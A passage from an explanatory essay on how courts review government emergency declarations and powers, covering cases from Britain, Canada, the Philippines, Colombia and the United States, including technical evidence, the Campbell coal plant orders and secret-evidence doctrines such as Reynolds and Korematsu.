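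The detainees still won, eight to one. Bingham pointed out that the government left British suspects at liberty when it thought them just as dangerous, and let foreign suspects go free if they agreed to leave for another country. The power to detain them therefore could not be strictly required, and it discriminated by nationality. The ruling did not release anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but Parliament replaced the power in March 2005.

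Lord Hoffmann alone denied that the emergency existed. He did not dispute that terrorists were plotting to kill people in Britain, but he argued that "the life of the nation" meant its institutions and its existence as a civil community, which Nazi Germany had threatened and al-Qaeda could not. He wrote that the real threat came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

Hoffmann's method resembles that of the American judges who defined an invasion or a payments deficit, since it needs no secret evidence. But his definition is so strict that, by his reasoning, even the suicide bombings that killed 52 people in London in July 2005 would not have been an emergency under the Convention. None of his colleagues accepted that threshold, and few governments would.

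The detainees then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously agreed with the British judges on both points in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* in February 2009. It gave the national authorities wide latitude in deciding whether an emergency existed, and noted that the 2005 bombings had confirmed their fears.

The Strasbourg judges held that their case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. They cited Northern Ireland, where an emergency had lasted for many years. But they added that the length of an emergency may affect whether a particular measure is proportionate. A claimant in Strasbourg therefore has a better chance of showing that a measure has gone on too long than that the emergency is over. Britain had dropped the detention power almost four years before this judgment.

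### Canada's nine days

The Canadian government declared a public order emergency on February 14, 2022, the first use of the Emergencies Act of 1988. Protesters against pandemic rules were blocking the centre of Ottawa with trucks, and others had disrupted border crossings. The government banned some assemblies and had banks freeze protesters' accounts, then revoked the declaration after nine days.

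In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court decided that the case against the declaration was worth hearing although the nine-day emergency was long over. He found the declaration unreasonable. The CCLA, a civil liberties association that brought one of the challenges, summarized his ruling in *Emergency is not in the eye of the beholder* as finding the declaration "not justified on the facts or the law". The government appealed and lost again on January 16, 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) confirms that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers, and that the measures infringed free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches.

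Both courts applied a reasonableness test, under which governments usually win. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, contrasts the unanimous appeal ruling with common law courts' habit of "reflexive deference". The Act's wording helps explain the result. It requires a threat to national security, as defined in the intelligence service's statute, and a situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Judges could compare the record with those conditions, which they could not have done if the Act had left "emergency" undefined.

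Reasonable people still disagreed about the facts. A public inquiry had concluded in 2023 that the government was justified (Unpublished, *Federal Court of Appeal decision on use of Emergencies Act expected Friday*, 2026). Mosley himself admitted that he might have agreed with the ministers had he been at the table with them. Justice Burton described this danger of hindsight after the war, in the Hawaii case, and it applies to any court that rules years later, however careful its reasoning.

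A late ruling cannot restore anyone's chance to protest, but it can clarify what the Act requires of the next cabinet, which is useful because nobody had used the Act before. Such a ruling would be far less useful to a person who is still detained, or whose business is still under emergency control, while the appeals continue.

### The countries compared

| Court | Basis for review | Standard | Outcome | Time taken |
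|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2017 | Constitution; any citizen may sue | Probable cause, on the facts the president had | Martial law upheld, 11–4 | 29 days from the petition |
| Philippines, 2018 and 2019 | The same | Sufficient evidence that the rebellion persists | Extensions upheld, 10–5 and 9–4 | Under ten weeks from each vote in Congress |
| Colombia, 2026 | Constitution; automatic | Sudden, extraordinary and unforeseeable events | Declaration struck down, 6–2 | Suspended after 38 days, struck down after 108 |
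| France, 2005 and 2016 | General urgent procedure | Manifest illegality | Requests rejected | Days |
| Israel, 2012 | General petition to the High Court | No fixed test; restraint while lawmakers worked on reform | Petition dismissed | 13 years |
| Britain, 2004 | Human rights law | Great deference on the emergency, close review of the measure | Emergency accepted, detention power condemned | Three years from the first detentions |
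| Strasbourg, 2009 | European Convention | The same approach | The same result | Seven years from the first detentions |
| Canada, 2024 and 2026 | Ordinary judicial review | Reasonableness | Declaration unlawful | 23 months, then two more years on appeal |

In five of these disputes, claimants argued that a real emergency had passed or should no longer continue, and they lost every time. Two of the disputes were in France, two in the Philippines and one in Israel. The Colombian and Canadian governments did lose, but those disputes were about whether they should have declared an emergency at all.

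Five defeats are too few to estimate the chance that the next challenge would fail. They are also not a representative sample, because these are prominent cases that reached senior courts. A government with a weak case can end the emergency before a court rules, as Arroyo did after eight days, and nobody counts that as a win for the challengers. In several of the five cases, the danger had plainly not gone away. Six months after the French judge's order of January 2016, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how the same judges would treat a government whose emergency really had ended.

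These cases offer some evidence of what courts can do. The Philippine judges heard evidence about a battle in progress and ruled within a month, so courts can do this work quickly. Their rulings also show that an express mandate to review an emergency does not guarantee a searching review, and the Canadian courts reviewed an emergency strictly without such a mandate. Colombia's result may not be due to its automatic review alone, because the Colombian and Philippine courts also faced different kinds of evidence. The Colombian judges examined public accounts that ten outside experts could check, while the Philippine judges depended on an army's count of its enemies.

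## Can judges assess an emergency that turns on technical facts?

Ten outside experts helped Colombia's judges decide whether the country faced a fiscal emergency. American judges who review an agency's technical decision usually have only the agency's file and the lawyers' arguments. In 1976 two D.C. Circuit judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about what someone in that position should do.

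### Lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages, and the makers of lead additives sued. Lead from car exhaust clearly reached people's blood, but so did lead from food, water and paint, and nobody could say how much of the harm came from cars. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a law meant to prevent harm lets an agency act on a significant risk without "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

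Bazelon voted with Wright but thought judges should not weigh the studies. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He thought courts should make the agency disclose its evidence, hear its critics and explain its decision, so that other scientists could find any mistakes. Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. He wrote that this review is modest but "cannot be carried out in a vacuum of understanding", because a judge who does not understand the subject cannot recognize an arbitrary decision.

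If someone claimed that a technical emergency was over, Bazelon would ask whether the government had published its latest measurements and answered its critics. Leventhal would also read the measurements. Bazelon's method is safer for a judge who knows no science, but a government could follow every procedure and still prolong an emergency on poor evidence. A judge using Leventhal's method could catch that, but might misread the evidence. In *Ethyl*, Wright and the main dissenter, Malcolm Wilkey, both examined the lead studies at length and reached opposite conclusions. Later evidence favoured Wright. A national health survey found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

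In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a nuclear licensing case, the Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's approach. It held that judges generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires.

### Deference on facts and on law

Five years later the Court told judges to be careful with Leventhal's approach too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in a sealed underground repository would release nothing harmful. Nobody had built one, so nobody could test the assumption. The D.C. Circuit rejected it, in another opinion by Bazelon, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983) that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential". She contrasted such predictions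 with "simple findings of fact". She also checked that the commission had admitted the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere to allow for it.

A claim that a danger has passed usually involves both a factual question, such as whether infections or blackouts have fallen, and a prediction about whether they will stay low after the government lifts its measures. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer most to forecasts, which gives a government a reason to defend an emergency with them.

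From 1984, courts also deferred to agencies on many questions of law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts noted that Congress may still give an agency discretion to define a term, and that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most review of federal agencies, still requires deference on policy and facts. In 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Court repeated O'Connor's words about being most deferential.

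The line between law and fact is hard to draw in technical cases. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on medicines. Judges must now answer that as a question of law, though Kagan thought it needed a scientist. The same problem arises when an emergency statute requires a "shortage" of electricity. The number of missing megawatts is a fact, but how many must be missing depends partly on what "shortage" means. A judge who treats more of the dispute as a question of meaning owes the government less deference.

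### Experts for the judge

A court that holds a trial can get technical help from each side's expert witnesses. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the evidence. They ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often the method gives wrong answers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that this would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

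Judges can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, but few do. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed one. Judges can also use a technical adviser, who explains the subject to them in private. The economist Carl Kaysen did this in the early 1950s for a Boston judge hearing an antitrust case against a maker of shoe machinery. An adviser is quicker than a witness, but the parties don't hear the advice, so they can't correct mistakes in it.

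The largest American experiment with neutral experts concerned silicone breast implants. Regulators restricted the implants in 1992 because manufacturers had not shown they were safe. Many thousands of women sued, claiming silicone had given them lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Some juries awarded millions of dollars, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

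In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama, who was managing the federal cases before trial, set up a national science panel. A separate group looked for candidates without ties to either side, and the lawyers could comment on them. Pointer appointed four scientists, one each from epidemiology, immunology, rheumatology and toxicology. They reported at the end of 1998 that the evidence did not show that silicone implants caused these diseases. Lawyers then questioned them on video so that other courts could use their testimony.

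The report weakened the remaining claims and helped to settle many of them, but other evidence also contributed. Several large studies had reached similar conclusions, and the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, agreed in 1999. The women's lawyers challenged the panel's neutrality, objecting that one member had dealings with a defendant company while serving on the panel, but Pointer kept him on.

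The effect of silicone on the body did not change during the panel's two years of work. A court reviewing an emergency lacks that advantage, and two years is too long to study an outbreak or a power shortage. Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon, used four technical advisers and needed only months in 1996 to conclude that the women's scientific evidence on disease was too weak to put before a jury. But he postponed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel had reported.

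These methods also suit some lawsuits better than others. A court reviewing an agency's decision must normally rely on the documents the agency had at the time, so it has little use for a panel of its own. But in the National Guard cases, the judges could take evidence about current conditions from police officers and federal officials.

### The pandemic

In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a church near San Diego asked the Supreme Court to block California's limit on attendance at worship services, which was the lower of 100 people or a quarter of a building's capacity. The Court refused, five to four, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that when to lift such restrictions was a "dynamic and fact-intensive matter" on which reasonable people could disagree. He thought elected officials should have especially broad latitude amid medical uncertainty,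 because judges know little about public health and, unlike elected officials, don't answer to voters.

Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (November 2020), the Court ruled the other way, again by five to four. It blocked New York's limits on worship, which were 10 people in the worst-affected zones and 25 in the next worst. The majority said that the justices were not public health experts, but that the Constitution still applied in a pandemic. It noted that shops and acupuncturists in the strictest zones could admit as many people as they liked. New York had already eased the limits for the congregations that sued, and Roberts dissented partly because he saw no need to act. The majority replied that the governor could reimpose the limits at any time.

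The two cases are not a clean test of whether judges defer less as an emergency goes on, because New York's limits were much stricter than California's and the Court's membership had changed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority in May, and Barrett joined the four dissenters from May to form a new majority. But Justice Neil Gorsuch treated time as relevant, writing that even if the Constitution had taken a holiday early in the pandemic, "it cannot become a sabbatical".

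The majority in *Cuomo* compared how the state treated different activities, but this comparison depended on the scientific assumption that an hour in a church is no riskier than a visit to a shop. The majority found it "hard to believe" that admitting more than ten people to a 1,000-seat church was more dangerous than what the state allowed elsewhere. Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that, according to medical experts, the virus spread most easily when people spent a long time close together indoors, talking or singing. The majority had a good point about the size of the building, but it offered no evidence about the length of the visit or the singing.

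A second *South Bay* ruling, in February 2021, was more careful. The Court blocked California's complete ban on indoor worship in the worst-hit areas but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Roberts, who had deferred to the state in May 2020, now thought that barring all worshippers from even the largest cathedral did not reflect expertise.

LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* collected 51 lower-court decisions, issued from September 2020 to July 2021, on challenges to federal agencies' pandemic measures under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agencies lost nearly 63 percent of them. Many of the measures concerned matters such as visas or eligibility for small-business loans, and LeClercq found that agencies had often followed the president's agenda, ignored contrary evidence or failed to explain their timing. The losses therefore do not show that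 judges often rejected the agencies' science. People also tend to sue over the measures that are hardest to defend, so agencies would probably have lost less often if every pandemic measure had been challenged.

Courts also kept one emergency measure in force after the government's health experts had decided it was unnecessary. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) allowed border officials to expel migrants quickly to limit the spread of COVID-19. In April 2022 the CDC announced it would end the policy the following month. Several states sued to keep it, and a federal judge in Louisiana ruled for them because the CDC had not first invited public comment. A judge in Washington later held the policy itself unlawful, but in December the Supreme Court suspended that ruling, five to four. The expulsions continued until the public health emergency expired in May 2023.

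Gorsuch had dissented in December. In a statement the following May, in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, he criticized the states for using a health order to deal with the number of people crossing the border. He hoped courts would not again help litigants "perpetuate a decree designed for one emergency to address another". He also called the pandemic restrictions possibly the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the country's peacetime history, and complained that courts had addressed only a few of them.

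The Louisiana ruling shows a weakness in Bazelon's approach of relying on procedure. A requirement to consult the public before acting can prevent a hasty emergency measure, but it can also delay the end of one.

### A coal plant in Michigan

President Trump's national energy emergency of January 2025 is still in force. The electricity orders associated with it rest on an older law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. That section lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a war, or when the secretary determines that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or "other causes". The Energy Department cites the president's declaration, but Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* that the declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an order.

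The J.H. Campbell plant, on Lake Michigan, burns coal and can produce 1,420 megawatts. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned since 2021 to close it on May 31, 2025, and had bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant as part of the replacement. Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator, known as MISO, approved the plan. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days. He has renewed the order each time it was due to expire, and has issued similar orders for plants in five other states.

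This was a new use of the power. Kranz found that the department issued eight such orders between 2020 and 2024, all during extreme weather and at the request of a utility or grid operator. Each lasted between one and four days. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) see a sharp break with earlier administrations, which had left grid reliability mainly to a specialist regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

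The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (January 2026) defends the second Campbell order. It relies first on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid and had rated MISO's region at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves in the summer of 2025. MISO had to issue alerts on more than 40 of 69 days that summer, and plants producing 1,575 megawatts had closed since the summer before. The rehearing order also cites a survey by MISO and its member states that projected a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in the summer of 2027, almost exactly Campbell's capacity, and 8.2 gigawatts by 2030.

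This forecast included data centres. A department report of July 2025 predicted that the grid would be unable to meet demand from new factories and AI data centres. Such forecasts are uncertain because they depend on how many of the planned data centres get built.

Opponents argued that the law required an imminent shortage. The Department of Energy answered that the statute does not contain the word "imminent", and that a secretary who waited until a blackout was near would act too late, since new power plants take years to build. Since 1981, its regulations had defined an emergency to include long periods of insufficient supply caused by poor planning. The argument is serious, but it makes the emergency very hard to end. If forecast demand through 2030 is enough to justify an emergency order, the department can renew a 90-day order for years, whatever happens in any given season.

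The challengers' best figures came from NERC, which was also the department's source. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), an essay by Jennifer Danis, whose institute filed a brief against the orders, points out that NERC's "elevated" rating for 2025 covered all of New England and almost all of the Midwest. On the department's logic, no plant in either region could safely close. NERC had also rated MISO's long-term risk "high" in 2024, then lowered it to "elevated" months later after finding a data error. In 2026 NERC rated MISO's summer risk "normal" without counting Campbell or the other plants under emergency orders.

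The new rating is strong evidence that the summer danger behind the first order had passed, but weaker evidence about winter. According to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), the department believes its orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, especially in the storms of early 2026. Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, which shows that the plant was useful but not that the grid would have failed without it. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a statement from lawyers for some of the challengers, says that nobody ever needed the plant's power. To settle whether the grid needed it, someone would have to work out which other plants could have run on those days.

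### What the D.C. Circuit decided

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order in the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what limited the secretary's power to act on a possible future shortfall. The government's lawyer replied that an order needed "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", Inside Climate News reported. According to The Regulatory Review, he also argued that only the secretary could decide how much risk was too much.

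On September 11, 2026, Pillard and two other D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. They interpreted "emergency" for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires. Because the two preceding parts of section 202 leave planning to the states and their utilities, the judges read the emergency power as a last resort. They held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. The circumstances the department had described in its order did not meet that test.

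On this reading, the judges did not need their own forecast of how much power the Midwest would use in 2030. The argument for deferring to experts was also weaker than usual, because the experts disagreed. The department had overruled a state regulator and a grid operator that had studied the closure for years.

But the order the court rejected had expired more than a year before the ruling. The department had issued five more by then, and it issued a seventh on November 13, as Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*. The owner had spent more than $300 million to keep Campbell open, and customers across the Midwest will probably pay most of it. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider because the ruling came "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit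 DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. On December 7, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced in *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026) that the court had refused the Department of Energy's own request for a rehearing.

The ruling concerned only the facts behind the first order. The department can argue that later orders rest on better evidence, such as the winter storms, and a court would have to examine that evidence. Opponents could cite the "normal" rating in response.

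### Which technical questions suit a court

Judges have done well when they could interpret a technical condition and compare it with the government's own account of the facts, as Pillard did. They are also good at noticing when a government's reasons do not fit its evidence, which is how agencies lost many of the pandemic cases. Judges can do both without being better at science than the agency.

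Judges can also make an agency reconsider a prediction that later events have put in doubt. After *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear commission continued to assume that the country would eventually have a permanent repository for its nuclear waste. By 2010 the government was trying to abandon Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site it had chosen. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, without making a prediction of its own, told the commission to study what would happen if no repository ever opened. The commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it did the work. A court could similarly require the government to justify an old emergency again with current data.

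Judges have done worse when they relied on common sense about a technical risk, as in the comparison of churches with shops. They also have no good way to tell what would have happened without an emergency measure, such as whether the Midwest would have had blackouts in January 2026 if Campbell had closed. Neutral experts could help, but judging by the implant panel, a thorough answer may take years. That delay would be a problem with AI, which changes within months.

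How quickly courts rule depends partly on how the legislature writes the law. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost sixteen months after the department issued the 90-day order, including the time Minnesota and Illinois spent asking the department to reconsider before they went to court. The Philippine Supreme Court must rule on martial law within 30 days of a petition. Congress could set a similar deadline for rulings on section 202(c) orders and make each renewal depend on a published measure of risk. NERC's seasonal ratings are a good candidate because its engineers publish them before each summer and winter, and neither the department nor the challengers control them.

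## Can a court rule when the evidence is secret?

Michigan could use NERC's ratings against the Energy Department because NERC publishes them. But in a dispute about terrorism, espionage or war, the government usually holds the best evidence of whether the danger has passed. The officials who want to keep their emergency powers therefore largely decide what the judge sees. Challengers may have little more than news reports, as in the Philippines.

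The US government can withhold secret evidence from a case altogether, under the state secrets privilege, or show it to the judge but not to the other side. IEEPA, the main emergency statute, expressly lets the government give classified information to the judge alone when someone challenges a decision based on it.

### The plane crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire in the air and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated the negligence as proved and awarded damages.

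The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him, six to three, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges may not abandon control over evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But he held that a judge who sees a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets should not insist on reading the document, even alone. Vinson inferred that danger from the plane's mission and the importance of air power. He also thought the widows could manage without the report, because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The widows later settled for 75 percent of the original award.

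In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned on the internet that the government had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered the one about his plane. It showed that the bomber had flown without heat shields that Air Force orders required to prevent engine fires. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear but gave no details.

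The families sued to reopen the settlement, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts. Aldisert (2005) ruled against them for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in *Herring v. United States*. The Air Force secretary had objected to revealing the airplane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". Aldisert read "its" as referring to the whole bomber, not just the equipment on board, so the objection could have been truthful. He also noted that the report named the electronics squadron and said the mission required a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. He thought a judge half a century later could hardly tell what might have interested a Soviet spy.

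Even if those details needed protection in 1953, they did not explain the fire. A judge could have read the report privately, removed them, and given the widows the evidence of negligence. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues in a book on the case that the Court could have ordered such a reading, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*.

### How the privilege can end a case

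Under *Reynolds* and later decisions, a claim of privilege goes through these steps:

1. The head of the department that controls the information considers it personally and makes a formal claim.
2. The judge decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should check the claim, if necessary by reading the evidence in private.
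3. If the claim succeeds, the evidence is out of the case, however badly the other side needs it.
4. The case continues if the remaining evidence is enough. If it is not, the challenger loses. Lower courts have also dismissed cases in which the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

Courts dismiss a few suits at the start because their whole subject is secret. The precedent is *Totten v. United States* (1875), in which the estate of a Civil War spy sued for his pay. The Cato Institute's *State Secrets Sidestep* explains that courts generally apply this rule only to secret contracts with the government. The rule should not block a challenge to an emergency that the president has publicly declared.

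Losing the evidence to secrecy is a greater risk. In a 2011 case about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding both a claim and the defence to it, the court should leave the parties where they were. In a lawsuit about an emergency, the government would therefore keep its emergency powers.

In a criminal case, the government must either reveal evidence the defendant needs or risk losing the prosecution. A person on trial for breaking an emergency order may therefore have more leverage than one who sues to end the emergency. Congress could give civil challengers similar leverage by requiring the government to prove that the danger continues, and by telling judges to assume it has ended if the government withholds the proof. The trial judge in *Reynolds* similarly treated negligence as established after the government withheld its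 accident report. The drawback is that judges would have to assume a real danger had ended if the government could prove it only by exposing a spy.

### A secret that everyone knew

In *United States v. Husayn* (2022), also known as *United States v. Zubaydah*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the state secrets privilege to information that was already widely known. The CIA tortured Abu Zubaydah, whom it took for a senior member of al-Qaeda, and later held him at a secret site in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights found beyond reasonable doubt that the site was in Poland, and Poland's former president had said that the CIA set it up with his knowledge. Zubaydah sought documents and testimony from two former CIA contractors to give to Polish prosecutors.

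The CIA's director objected that the contractors' answers would confirm or deny Poland's cooperation, and that foreign intelligence services would then trust the agency less. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed because confirmation by an insider removes doubts that press reports leave. He thought Zubaydah had little need to prove the location, since Zubaydah's lawyer had told the Court, "We know where Abu Zubaydah was." Seven justices agreed that the location was privileged, and six voted to dismiss the case. Justice Elena Kagan accepted the privilege but wanted the contractors to testify about Zubaydah's treatment without naming the country.

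Howe observed in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture* that the decision could make the privilege easier to use in future. But the case was unusual because Zubaydah sought only evidence, so nothing remained of his case once the Court blocked it. Someone challenging an emergency might still be able to rely on public evidence.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, noted that the government had claimed the state secrets privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021. Former officials have estimated that between half and 90 percent of classified material does not need to be secret. *State Secrets That Aren't Secret*, by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, argues that dismissals have given the executive the final say on whether its conduct was legal.

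### What the justices did not know in *Korematsu*

The government can also mislead judges without claiming any privilege, as it did in the 1944 case on the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen living in California, for disobeying the army's order to leave. A report by General John DeWitt, the army commander in the region, misled the justices by claiming that people of Japanese ancestry had been using illegal radio transmitters and signalling to ships from the shore.

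The Justice Department knew that other agencies contradicted DeWitt. The Federal Communications Commission had told him in detail that it had found no illegal transmissions, and the FBI had also rejected his claims. Katyal, the government's top lawyer at the Supreme Court, adds in his 2011 statement *Confession of Error* that naval intelligence had found only a small percentage of Japanese Americans to be a potential threat, and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. Department lawyers had warned that keeping the naval intelligence findings from the Court "might approximate the suppression of evidence".

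*Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction* (Patel, 1984) traces the changes to one footnote in the government's brief. The first draft disclosed that DeWitt's claims about radios and signals conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". A revision replaced "information" with the department's "views", which made the conflict sound like a difference of opinion. The final version did not mention the conflict. Two department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, had fought to keep the disclosure. Burling told his superiors that DeWitt's statements were intentional falsehoods.

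The War Department had also changed DeWitt's report. The army's first printed version said that lack of time was not the reason for removing people without individual hearings. The government was telling the courts the opposite, so the War Department had the passage rewritten and the earlier copies destroyed.

Researchers found the lawyers' memos decades later, and in 1983 Korematsu asked the federal court in San Francisco to vacate his conviction. The government neither defended the conviction nor admitted wrongdoing, and proposed to drop the case without any findings. Judge Marilyn Patel refused and vacated the conviction because the courts had worked from "a selective record" and depended on the government for the facts. She did not decide whether a full record would have changed the result in 1944. As a trial judge, she could not overturn the Supreme Court's legal ruling, which the Court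 did not disown until 2018.

### A judge reading alone

The dispute in *Reynolds* was about one document, and a judge who read it privately would probably have seen that the Air Force's claim was weak. Private reading would have done little in *Korematsu*, because DeWitt's report was public by January 1944 and the justices lacked the evidence against it. Judges cannot easily tell what is missing when they read only what the government has selected.

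That problem is worse when a court must decide whether a danger has passed, because the answer may depend on many reports from several agencies, including recent ones that contradict the official position. A judge could order the government to produce the contradictory reports too, and require a named official to swear that the search was complete. But someone would still have to know enough to notice if a report was missing.

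### Lawyers with security clearances

Lawyers for the challenger can look for such gaps if they have security clearances. After the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that prisoners at Guantanamo could seek habeas corpus, their lawyers read classified evidence in a secure office near Washington. They could not discuss most of it with their clients, who were often the only people who could point out a mistake. Even so, the prisoners won more than half of the cases that trial judges decided in the first two years.

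One of them was Adnan Latif, a Yemeni who said he had travelled to the region for treatment of an old head injury. The government relied mainly on an intelligence report of an interview after his capture in late 2001, in which he supposedly admitted fighting for the Taliban. Judge Henry Kennedy found the report too unreliable and ordered Latif's release in 2010.

In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to set that order aside. It held that courts must presume that an official report accurately records what the person interviewed told the government, unless the prisoner shows otherwise. Judges need not presume that the person was telling the truth, but Latif denied making the admissions at all, so the accuracy of the record was the central dispute. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, thought the presumption suited routine paperwork but not a report produced in wartime by a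 secret process that the judges knew little about. The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's appeal in June 2012, and he died at Guantanamo that September.

The presumption makes cleared lawyers much less useful, because they may find good reasons to doubt a report and still fail to overcome the presumption. If judges applied it to intelligence about a continuing emergency, the government would start with an advantage on the evidence that most needs testing.

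### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

In 1997 Britain introduced special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person and their ordinary lawyers cannot attend. Special advocates can cross-examine officials and argue for more disclosure, but once they have read the secret file, they generally may not discuss the case with the person without permission.

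In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Belmarsh detainees' case, the Strasbourg court accepted that Britain faced an emergency but held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. General accusations are not enough if the decisive evidence is secret. For example, the government had accused two of the men of raising large sums of money but had not told them how it linked the money to terrorism. The court found the proceedings unfair to those two and to two others.

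The House of Lords applied the rule a few months later to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Lord Hoffmann, who had denied in 2004 that there was an emergency, thought the Strasbourg court was wrong but followed it. The government then revoked the orders against some suspects rather than disclose more. The rule is a real safeguard because it made the government choose between keeping its evidence secret and keeping an order in force. But it developed in cases about individual liberty, and a court might not require the same disclosure when someone challenges a whole emergency.

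Canada first relied on judges alone to test secret evidence. In 2003, the government detained Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, under a security certificate, which allows it to detain and deport a foreigner as a danger to the country. A judge reviewed the evidence against him with no one to contest it. In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held this procedure unconstitutional. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that even a conscientious judge cannot replace an informed opponent. The next year, Parliament created special advocates to fill that role. The case against Charkaoui collapsed in 2009 after the government withdrew evidence it did not want to disclose.

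In another Canadian case from 2009, Justice Richard Mosley, who later ruled on the trucker protests, reviewed the certificate against Hassan Almrei, a Syrian whom Canada had detained in 2001. Special advocates took part in the review. Mosley found that there had been reasonable grounds to consider Almrei a danger in 2001 but that there no longer were. He also found that the government had breached its duty to present the evidence fully and fairly. The case shows that a court can use secret evidence to find that a danger has ended, although assessing one man is much easier than assessing a threat to a country.

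### Advisers to the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents. It usually hears only from the government. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint an outside adviser with a security clearance when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an adviser unnecessary. The adviser helps the judges and does not represent the target.

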